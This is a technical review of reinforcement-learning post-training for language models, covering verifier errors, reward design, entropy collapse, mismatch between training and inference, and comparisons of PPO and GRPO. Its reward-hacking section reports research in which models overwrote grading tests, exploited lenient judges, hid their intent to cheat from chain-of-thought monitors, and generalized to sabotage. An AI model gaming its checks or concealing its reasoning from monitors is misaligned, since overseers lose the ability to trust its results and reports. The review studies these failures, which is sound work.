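Real verifiers make different errors depending on what they do. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the answers these checkers accept are correct, but that they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics and 35% to 58% in general science. Settings also matter a great deal, as four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

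Test suites for code make the opposite error, passing wrong programs when the tests don't cover their mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined such errors in a widely used set of programming problems instead of inserting artificial ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, while accuracy on held-out problems changed by only 0.2. According to the survey, these false positives did not grow over 800 updates, so the model apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests.

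Language models used as judges are riskier, since some accept responses with no content. The survey describes tests in which judges approved a single colon as a response. On average, Llama-3-70B approved lone symbols and stock openings 80.6% of the time, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. Policies learn to produce these openings during training. In one run, 94% of outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 updates.

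Fine-tuning the judge on the tokens that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it across two datasets. A new search still found tokens that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. Another remedy is to use a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer, which added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each update take 6% longer.

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to its usefulness as a reward. One trained verifier judged answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the final model by only 0.8 points. Training also changes the answers being checked, so a verifier's initial error rate may not last. Most of the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used Qwen.

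### Rewarding the steps

Process rewards are meant to assess the reasoning, which a check of the final answer does not. However, the models that score the steps are easy to exploit. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, rephrasing the responses removed 43% of the gain in process reward, which means much of the gain had come from style. In another, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on process scores dropped from 71% to 31% on GSM8K.

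Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, combine the two kinds of reward so that correctness always comes first. Their method ranks the answers in a group by whether they are correct, then uses the process score to order answers with the same result. The advantage depends only on the rank:

Â = 2 − 4(rank − 1)/(G − 1),

where G is the number of answers. In a group of six with three correct answers, the best-written wrong answer ranks fourth and gets −0.4. Ranking by process score alone could have given it +2.

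Averaged over seven mathematics tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 42.1% with this method, 37.4% with GRPO rewarding correctness alone, and 39.5% with the best weighted sum of the two rewards. Each result comes from a single run, and the scores are low overall. The GRPO model reached 64.3% on MATH-500, the same score Hochlehnert and colleagues measured before any training, so some of the difference may reflect how well each model learned the answer format. On multiple-choice medical questions, the method scored 65.2% and GRPO 62.7%.

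Longer training exposed the weakness of the process score. The next table compares a normal run on MATH with one three times as long:

| Method and length of run | Accuracy | Process score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on summed rewards, normal | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO on summed rewards, three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| Correctness first, normal | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
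| Correctness first, three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

Both models learned to write answers that the process scorer rated highly, but neither became more accurate. Ranking answers by correctness first limited the loss in accuracy to half a point. This ranking does not protect against a faulty verifier, because a wrong answer that the verifier accepts outranks every answer it rejects. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the process score alone determines the update.

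### Tasks without a checkable answer

For open-ended tasks, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge model checks one by one. This makes it possible to train on medical advice or essays, but it adds a second source of error, since the criteria may leave out what matters and a better judge cannot fix that. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in medicine where a weak judge became less reliable as training went on. Of the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend, but when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts.

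The easier a judge's bias is to find by chance, the sooner a policy exploits it. In an experiment that planted eight biases in judges, policies found six after 68 to 478 updates and never found the other two.

A model can also supply its own reward by treating the most common of its answers as correct. In one study, 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were, because when the majority answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and still correctly got a reward of zero. Training on a small set of test questions with this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. The method tends to fail over longer runs on large training sets. In one such run, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates while the reward kept rising. Checking a small share of answers independently prevented much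 of this. In one experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems averted collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but labels for a random 20% did not help.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the answer

Even a perfect outcome reward says nothing about how the model reached its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether the written steps matter. They cut the reasoning off after each token and measured how likely the model was to give the same final answer. If p_k is that probability after k of T tokens, then

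importance = average over k of D(p_k, p_T),

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal. A value near zero means that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. The measure is somewhat harsh on a model that finds the answer halfway and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it.

A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. Another language model receives the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without the question. The reasoning counts as sufficient if that model gives the same answer both times.

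Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and matrix operations. Training improved accuracy, but importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

To check whether such reasoning improved accuracy, they trained the model again to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended low, the version without reasoning was about 5 points more accurate on average. Where either measure had ended high, the version with reasoning was 18 points more accurate. The models were small and the problems fairly short, and a model may depend much more on its reasoning in a long olympiad problem that it could not answer immediately.

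Two remedies raised both importance and sufficiency. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 64 written explanations from a stronger model before GRPO. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, this raised importance from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from under 0.1 to about 0.65, and it also improved accuracy. The second was adding importance or sufficiency to the reward, which did not lower accuracy. It needs no such explanations, but it does not teach the model to solve tasks on which it almost always fails.

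### Reward hacking in programming environments

Programming agents can sometimes cheat by altering the tests that grade them. Gupta and Joshi describe two controlled experiments on this behavior. In the first, only two of eight models learned to overwrite the tests through reinforcement fine-tuning alone. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of these models began to cheat within 100 updates, and their true performance collapsed. Removing the cheating examples beforehand prevented this.

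In the second experiment, the small model Phi-4-mini ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of problems. The researchers identified a pattern in the network's internal activity that accompanied cheating and reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it. This reduced cheating to 24.9% and raised the share of solved problems to 12.0%. Securing the tests is simpler where possible. In an audit of agents that use tools, it cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing legitimate success.

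In March 2025, OpenAI reported similar behavior in its own training. A reasoning model had found ways to pass programming tests without doing the work. A monitoring model given its reasoning caught 95% of these cases, compared with 60% for one given only its actions. OpenAI then tried penalizing reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed this in its reasoning, which made the cheating harder to detect.

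In an experiment reported in November 2025, Anthropic gave a model documents about known ways to cheat and trained it in real training environments on programming tasks that allowed them. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other settings, for example by trying to sabotage code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those tasks reduced the wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the cheating continued. Because Anthropic supplied the knowledge and picked tasks that were open to abuse, the experiment does not show how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

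## Why training runs become unstable

Training can break down even when the reward is accurate. A run may improve a model for hundreds of updates and then ruin it, which researchers call a collapse. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that collapses in their runs were often irreversible. Going back to an earlier checkpoint and changing the clipping range, the length limit or the questions did not rescue training.

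### What a failing run looks like

Developers watch several measurements during training. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, recommends tracking the first four in this table, and the experiments below show why the last two matter:

| Measurement | Usual course | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Rises steadily | Swings widely, or rises while held-out accuracy falls |
| Held-out accuracy | Rises along with the reward | Stalls or falls |
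| Entropy | Stays in a moderate range | Drops to near zero, or climbs until the model writes gibberish |
| Answer length | Often grows on reasoning tasks | Shrinks abruptly, or runs up to the token limit |
| Gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) | Stays fairly even | Spikes or keeps growing |
| Gap between the generating and training software's token probabilities | Stays small | Keeps growing |

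No single measurement is enough to judge a training run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another run, the entropy of a search agent collapsed at step 30. Small held-out tests can also mislead. A ranking based on 36 test questions changed when Verma used 500.

### Falling entropy

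As entropy approaches zero, a model's answers to the same question become nearly identical. More groups of answers then receive identical rewards, and these groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this decline in 11 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on mathematics or programming without a KL penalty or any other measure to preserve entropy. In runs of 2,400 updates, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200. By update 800, both figures were above 93%.

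Held-out accuracy R followed entropy H closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a. A fall in entropy from 1 to 0.1 adds 1.61a to accuracy, but the remaining fall to zero adds only 0.105a. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Switching from GRPO to two other algorithms did not change the curve.

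A good fit does not prove that low entropy causes the ceiling. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, and would do so even if the model were just running out of problems it could learn from. Cui and colleagues note that other projects, using different models or off-policy data, saw different patterns.

Their explanation of the decline itself is more solid. For a small update that changes each token's score before the softmax by Δz, entropy changes by about

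ΔH = −Cov( log π, Δz ),

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, which gives an entropy of 0.325. Raising the likely token's score by 0.1 lowers entropy to 0.306, while raising the unlikely token's score by the same amount increases it to 0.345. The policy gradient raises scores in proportion to the advantage, so entropy falls when the tokens that earn high advantages are mostly ones the model already favored. In the experiments, this was true for most of training.

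Cui and colleagues therefore limited updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to those with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source training library verl, gives their results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of seven benchmarks |
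|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.8% | 16.2% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 35.6% | 22.3% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 32.3% | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 36.8% | 30.8% | 52.2% |

This is better evidence that low entropy limits models' performance than the fitted curve is, because the researchers changed entropy directly. But the average gain was only 2 points for a 7-billion-parameter model.

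More entropy is not always better. Across five versions of Verma's search agent, entropy collapsed in the first and exploded in the next two, and raising the upper clipping limit was not enough to fix the fourth. Only the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, settled into shrinking oscillations. Some loss of entropy is also expected, because a model that has learned a task should be more certain of its answers. The loss is a concern when the model becomes more certain than its accuracy justifies. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with a more severe entropy collapse were also more poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

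### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Most training systems use one program to generate rollouts, such as vLLM or SGLang, and another to compute updates, such as FSDP or Megatron. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round them at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. This makes training off-policy from the first update. The differences are occasionally extreme; Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in one program and 0 in the other.

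Small errors matter because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If the training program makes every token 0.1% more likely than the generating program did, a 100-token answer becomes 1.001¹⁰⁰ = 1.105 times as likely, and a 10,000-token answer about 22,000 times as likely. Independent errors of 0.1% in random directions would mostly cancel, leaving a typical difference of only 10% after 10,000 tokens.

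Measured errors are larger than that. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, ran Qwen3-8B's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems through both programs and found a KL divergence of 0.00064 per token. Over 10,000 tokens, about the average answer length in their tests, this adds up to 6.4, or a factor of about 600 in the answer's probability.

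In theory, importance sampling fixes the mismatch exactly. It multiplies each answer's contribution by the answer's probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. In practice, a few answers get enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing. swift's *training inference mismatch*, a documentation page for another training library, suggests tracking the effective share of samples,

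1 / average of (w/w̄)²,

where w is an answer's weight and w̄ the average weight. For four answers with weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.7, the share is 0.29, so the four are worth little more than one.

Truncated importance sampling (TIS), which Yao and colleagues proposed for this problem, corrects each token separately and caps the correction. Let mₜ be the probability of token t in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program, both with the weights that wrote the answer. TIS multiplies the token's usual PPO or GRPO gradient by

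min( mₜ, C ),

where C is a cap, often 2 or so. A token with a probability of 1% in the generating program and 50% in the training program would have a weight of 50 without the cap, and its noise could dominate the update. The cap introduces some bias in exchange for much less noise.

IcePop, a method for mixture-of-experts models, discards such tokens instead. Zhou, in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning*, gives its weight as

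mₜ if α ≤ mₜ ≤ β, and 0 otherwise,

where α and β are fixed limits. The reasoning is that when the two programs disagree this strongly, the gradient is more likely to be noise than a useful signal.

In the lecture *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared TIS with simpler corrections, using PPO and a model with half a billion parameters. Only TIS worked consistently. Many systems recompute the old probabilities in the training program and ignore those from the generating program, which can cause entropy collapse. Putting the generating program's probability directly into PPO's clipped ratio also failed. If the two programs' probabilities for a token differ by 25%, the ratio is outside the usual 20% limit before any update. Uncapped weights amplified noise and made training unstable.

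TIS also worked when 8-bit arithmetic deliberately made the mismatch larger. Generating answers took about 70% of training time in a run with a 32-billion-parameter model, and 8-bit arithmetic made generation faster but less accurate. 8-bit generation with TIS matched 16-bit generation with TIS and beat 16-bit generation without it.

### Rounding as the source of the mismatch

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that removing the mismatch is better than correcting for it. Most laboratories train with BF16, a 16-bit number format that covers a wide range but rounds coarsely. If a token's score is about 20, rounding it to BF16 can shift it by up to 0.06, which changes the token's odds by about 6%. In FP16, an older 16-bit format that rounds more finely, the largest shift is about 0.008.

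FP16 has a narrow range, so very small gradients can become zero. A standard remedy is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number.

To test the two formats, Qi and colleagues used 1,460 MATH problems that DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should eventually reach nearly 100% on these training problems, since the model could already solve all of them sometimes. The table shows the results, with two figures where the paper reports separate peaks in two training frameworks:

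| Method | Number format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS | BF16 | 82% and 88% | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with one weight per answer, discarding weights above 3 | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain policy gradient with importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The gap between the two programs grew before runs collapsed, so it may serve as an early warning. In a further test, Qi and colleagues kept training in BF16 but generated answers in a 32-bit format, and the run became stable. Since the algorithm had not changed, the instability must have come from numerical precision. This remedy made generation nearly three times slower, whereas FP16 caused no slowdown.

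Under FP16, the algorithms tested performed almost identically. Some of the reported advantages of newer GRPO variants may therefore come from tolerating rounding errors better, and a comparison in BF16 may not show which algorithm learns best from accurate gradients. The main test was artificial, with one small model trained repeatedly on a small set of problems, but BF16 runs also failed in other settings, including one with a 3-billion-parameter model that became unstable after about 150 steps.

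### Changing experts

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts. A small router scores them for every token and activates the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last of these spots, a tiny rounding error can change which one processes the token.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, Ma and colleagues found that about 10% of routing decisions differed between the generating and training programs, and that 94% of tokens went to different experts in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs was 0.0015 per token, more than twice the figure for the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

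Training also changes the routing. Zheng, Liu and colleagues report that about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer were different after each update. A token's probability can then change sharply even though the weights have barely changed, which makes GRPO's token ratios unreliable.

Their remedy, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for each answer,

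s = ( π(y) / π_old(y) )^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens in answer y. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If every token becomes 0.1% more likely, s is 1.001 for an answer of any length, instead of 22,000 for one with 10,000 tokens. Random jumps in individual tokens mostly average out. GSPO then applies PPO's clipping to the whole answer, with very tight limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004, so it would clip this answer if the advantage were positive. It clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO does, yet Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that it learned faster.

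Routing replay instead fixes the experts. Ma and colleagues record which ones the generating program chose for each token and make the training program use the same ones. The weight on expert i is

gᵢ = Iᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ Iⱼ exp(zⱼ),

where Iᵢ is 1 if the generating program chose expert i and 0 otherwise, and zᵢ is the router's score in the training program. Because the formula still uses the current scores, the router can keep learning. Replay halved the KL divergence between the programs, bringing it close to that of the ordinary model.

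Ma and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics in runs of up to 180 steps, each of which sampled 2,048 answers:

| Starting model | Updates per step | Method | Best average score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8% | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.8% | None |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with replay | 68.1% | None |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2% | Step 60 |
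| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 66.2% | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with replay | 71.8% | None |
| Pretrained | 1 | GRPO | 61.7% | Step 105 |
| Pretrained | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 69.2% | None |
| Pretrained | 1 | GRPO with replay | 70.7% | None |

The runs with one update per step are the most informative because every answer comes from the current weights, so outdated answers cannot have caused the collapses. Replay prevented these collapses by changing only the choice of experts. Shortly after step 60, when GRPO collapsed on the fine-tuned model, the two programs' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%.

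The smaller differences in score are less certain because each result is the best of many tests in a single run. But the same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where GRPO collapsed at around step 90 with a best score of 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. GRPO with replay stayed stable and reached 38.6%.

### Stale rollouts

A rollout becomes stale when the policy changes after generating it. This happens whenever a system makes several updates from one batch. In asynchronous training, generation continues during updates, so parts of the same answer may come from different versions of the model.

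Wrong answers are the main source of instability, as *Tapered off policy reinforce*, an informal reading note by yaaang, explains. Training lowers the probability of a wrong answer. If the model trains on answers it has just generated, it soon stops producing that answer, so training stops lowering its probability. If the answer remains in a stored data set, training keeps lowering it. For a token with probability π, the slope of log π with respect to the token's score (logit) is 1 − π, which stays close to 1 as π approaches zero. A plain policy gradient can therefore drive the score down without limit, and eventually the model writes nonsense. PPO's clipping prevents this by removing the downward gradient once the token's probability has fallen far enough.

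Clipping also discards useful information. If a rare token in a correct answer rises from 1% to 1.3%, its ratio of 1.3 exceeds the usual limit of 1.2, and it drops out of further updates on that batch. Such tokens may include the words that begin a new line of reasoning. CISPO keeps them by maximizing

sg( clip(ρₜ) ) Âₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where ρₜ is PPO's probability ratio and sg means that the program treats the clipped ratio as a fixed number. The token above would still contribute, with its weight capped at the upper limit.

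The mismatch between programs and the staleness of an answer multiply each other. As Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, point out, the ratio between a token's current probability and the one it had in the generating program is

mₜ × ρₜ.

verl handles the two parts separately. It uses one policy for the program that generated the answer, a second as the reference point for clipping, and a third for the model in training. Importance weights correct for the difference between the first two, and clipping limits the distance between the last two.

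The GSPO paper, from Alibaba, calls GRPO's objective ill-posed because it corrects each token separately although the reward applies to the whole answer. Zheng, Lin and colleagues, also at Alibaba, later took a different view. They show that token corrections approximate the whole-answer correction when every ratio is close to 1. If each ratio is 1 + δₜ, their product is roughly 1 + Σδₜ. With δₜ = 0.001, this gives 1.1 for 100 tokens, close to the exact value of 1.105. For 10,000 tokens it gives 11, when the exact value is about 22,000. Token ratios are therefore sound only if the mismatch and staleness are small enough for the length of the answers.

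Their experiments with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model fit this view. A plain policy gradient with importance weights was the most stable method when answers were fresh, but training needed both clipping and routing replay when each batch was used for several updates. A drawback of replay is that it trains the model with experts that its own router might no longer choose. *PR2* (2026) adds that the recorded routing choices also go stale, so replay remains stable only while they stay close to the current ones. To address this, it predicts how the routing will change.

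Moderate staleness need not lower the performance ceiling, as Khatri and colleagues' runs with continuous generation showed.

### Sparse rewards and answer length

The reward can also destabilize a run without being wrong. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge and Reasoning Augmented Learning for Language Model Assisted Antimicrobial Decision Support*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to advise on antibiotics. The reward compared its searches and answers with those of a stronger model, giving partial credit for similar wording or meaning. The full method stayed stable for all 3,500 steps. The researchers then removed one component at a time:

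| Component removed | Gradients became unstable at about |
|---|---|
| Partial credit for similar answers | Step 600 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | Step 1,700 |
| Matching of parts of words | Step 2,200 |
| Penalty for repetition | Step 3,300 |

Removing partial credit did the most damage. The effect of the clipping limit is surprising, because a tighter limit allows only smaller changes. Perhaps the tighter limit kept rare tokens from becoming more likely and so reduced entropy. Each version ran only once, so the order of the last two components could be due to chance. Much of the instability doesn't appear in the final scores, because the researchers tested the checkpoint with the highest training reward. Without partial credit, the model scored 0.814 on hospital cases, compared with 0.841 for the full method.

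*RPO* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes instability to sparse rewards. In its method, the model continues from part of an earlier correct answer instead of starting from scratch, which makes the rollouts in a group more alike and the gradient less noisy. The method also favors short answers to keep rewards from becoming too similar. A correct answer 100 tokens shorter than the group's average earns 0.73, while one of average length or longer earns 0.5.

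A reward like this could shorten answers indefinitely, because the average length falls as the answers get shorter. The developers' runs did not collapse, but adding the length reward to ordinary GRPO lowered average accuracy from 49.1% to 47.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 65.6% to 63.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Answer length can also change abruptly without any length reward. For example, faulty model judges led models to write empty answers, and a frozen critic's scores drove answers to the token limit. An abrupt change is a reason to read the answers, because length alone does not reveal the cause.

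### Independent tests of the repairs

Several of these repairs have little effect when training is already stable. Zhou trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for 675 steps with each method, keeping the other settings mostly the same. The model averaged 38.0% on six mathematics benchmarks before training. It reached 47.8% with GRPO, 47.5% with GSPO, 47.4% with TIS, 47.3% with IcePop and 46.4% with CISPO. These differences are too small to rank the methods from single runs, but they give no reason to expect a repair to raise accuracy when training is already stable. Yao and colleagues found that TIS did not always help a 1.5-billion-parameter model, though it did no harm.

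The independent evidence is strongest for TIS and GSPO. Ma et al. and Qi et al. both found that TIS delayed collapse but did not always prevent it. GSPO outlasted TIS in Qi et al.'s BF16 tests, although one GSPO run ended after 1,200 steps with an invalid gradient. GSPO's developers attribute its stability to how it weights tokens, but *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that clipping matters much more than importance sampling in GRPO. If that also holds for GSPO, most of its benefit may come from clipping whole answers.

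The best outside evidence for CISPO comes from Khatri and colleagues, whose first comparisons favored it over DAPO's clipping. The outside evidence for IcePop is weaker. Zhou tested it on a model that doesn't use a mixture of experts, so the evidence that it helps the mixture-of-experts models it was designed for still comes only from its developers. KL-Cov and the switch to FP16 are also supported only by results from the groups that proposed them, while Clip-Cov has some outside support from Verma's search agent.

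*Relax* (2026), which describes a training system, reports an outside test of routing replay on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The test confirmed that replay reduces the mismatch, in this case by about 38%, but reward changed in the same way with and without it, so the test did not show that replay is always necessary. The slowdown depended on the software. Replay made each step 32% slower in verl but only 1.9% slower in the new system, while Ma and colleagues had measured a slowdown of about 3% in their own verl set-up.

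## PPO and group-based methods under one setup

Papers that introduce a new algorithm usually report that it beats the older ones, but each uses its own model, data and settings. A few groups have instead trained the same starting model with several algorithms. In most of these comparisons, PPO and GRPO score about the same.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of PPO and GRPO can easily use the same starting model and training questions. Matching the number of rollouts is harder, because GRPO needs several answers per question and PPO can work with one. Suppose GRPO samples 8 answers to each of 128 questions, or 1,024 rollouts per batch. PPO could train on the same number of rollouts, or on one answer per question, which would give it an eighth of the data. Wei and colleagues match the total number of rollouts and use the same policy objective for both methods, so only the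 advantages differ. The compute is still unequal, because PPO also trains a critic.

Tuning effort also affects the comparison. In DeepSeek's experiments, someone who tested PPO only at λ = 0.95 would have blamed the algorithm for results caused by a poor setting. The choice of checkpoint can favor one method too. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), GRPO's average fell from 56.2% at its best checkpoint to 53.8% at the end of training, while the paper's proposed method lost only 0.3 points.

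Those averages come from five training runs per method. GRPO's final score has a 95% confidence interval of 52.9% to 54.7%, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 to 1 point between runs. Two runs of the same algorithm would therefore typically differ by about a point. The new method finished 7.6 points ahead of GRPO, and its worst run beat GRPO's best, so that lead is too large to be random variation between runs.

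### RLOO, REINFORCE++ and DAPO

RLOO is a plain policy gradient without PPO's clipping. It compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group:

Âᵢ = rᵢ − mean of the other G − 1 rewards.

This equals G/(G − 1) times the difference from the full group's mean. Dr. GRPO uses the same advantage without that constant factor.

REINFORCE++ keeps the clipping but subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation, so it can work with one answer per question. The drawback is that a correct answer gets the same advantage whether the question is easy or hard. A version "with baseline" first subtracts the group's mean and then normalizes over the batch.

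DAPO computes advantages as GRPO does but drops the KL penalty. It raises the upper clipping limit, usually from 1.2 to 1.28, and penalizes answers that run too long. It also replaces groups whose answers all earn the same reward, a step called dynamic sampling. Finally, DAPO averages the loss over all tokens in a group, so a 1,000-token answer counts ten times as much as a 100-token one, whereas GRPO gives both answers equal weight.

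The next table uses the earlier example of eight answers, two of them correct. It assumes that half of all answers in the batch are correct and the batch's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, which falls to 0.4 after subtracting each group's mean.

| Method | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO and DAPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
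| REINFORCE++ | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | +1.88 | −0.63 |

Every method in the table except basic REINFORCE++ gives a correct answer three times the weight of a wrong one. These methods differ mainly in how much weight they give this question relative to the rest of the batch.

### Fourteen methods on one small model

Zhou tested GSPO, TIS and other repairs as part of a comparison of 14 methods on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. The group-based methods sampled eight answers per question, and answers could be up to about 8,000 tokens long. The table shows some of the results, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. SAPO is a GRPO variant that replaces the hard clipping limit with a gradual one.

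| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6% | 75.0% | 38.00% |
| DAPO | 24.7% | 81.7% | 45.68% |
| REINFORCE++ | 27.4% | 83.7% | 47.17% |
| GRPO | 29.3% | 84.1% | 47.83% |
| PPO | 30.4% | 83.1% | 47.91% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 29.4% | 84.1% | 48.22% |
| RLOO | 27.6% | 84.3% | 48.23% |
| Dr. GRPO | 29.9% | 84.3% | 48.59% |
| REINFORCE++ with baseline | 29.9% | 85.1% | 48.59% |
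| SAPO | 30.8% | 85.2% | 48.91% |

PPO and GRPO differ by 0.08 points. Each method has only one score, without repeated seeds or error bars, although Zhou presents the results as a clear ranking. The 14 averages have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, about the same as that of repeated GRPO runs in *Let Credit Follow Computation*. If Zhou's runs were equally noisy, 14 runs of the same algorithm could have produced a similar spread. DAPO scored 2 points below GRPO, so its last place might be real, but a second run could easily change the order of the other methods.

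All the methods improved the average by at least 7.7 points, far more than noise. But much of that gain may come from finishing within the token limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same starting model at 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 84.9% on MATH-500, close to the scores of Zhou's trained models. The limit of about 8,000 tokens presumably cut off many of the untrained model's answers. If so, the experiment mostly compares how well the methods teach a model to write shorter answers, and the methods may differ more when the model has to learn something harder.

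Zhou also reports that GRPO took nearly 30% less training time than PPO, a practical advantage when the scores are the same. The exact figure depends on the software and on how many answers PPO sampled per question, which Zhou does not state.

Other small comparisons differ on whether PPO matches GRPO. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) found the two comparable. *TPPO* (2026) proposes a PPO variant that trains the critic differently. In its tests, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score rose from 11.6% to 16.3% with ordinary PPO and to 19.0% with GRPO. The 2.7-point gap is about two to three times the noise expected between two single runs, so it is probably not just chance. The proposed variant scored 19.9%, which suggests that PPO's deficit came from how it trained its critic.

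### Training on Countdown

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct only on Countdown puzzles and then tested it on other tasks, including BIG-Bench Hard (23 difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions with ten options).

| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
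| GSM8K | 48.4% | 50.3% | 50.8% | 53.3% |
| MATH | 23.3% | 25.1% | 24.7% | 25.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 35.3% | 36.8% | 36.9% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8% | 27.1% | 28.2% | 30.0% |

PPO and GRPO are again about equal. Their half-point difference on GSM8K is within sampling error, since the benchmark has 1,319 test problems and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. DAPO's lead on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro is larger, but Lian reports only one result per method. DAPO came last in Zhou's comparison, where it included dynamic sampling.

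Lian found that dynamic sampling did not help. Accuracy stopped improving after about 75 steps, and each step took over 25% longer. Lian suggests that the filter can remove all the correct answers to a question, so the policy learns from the best of the wrong ones. This explanation is doubtful, because DAPO's filter drops whole groups rather than single answers.

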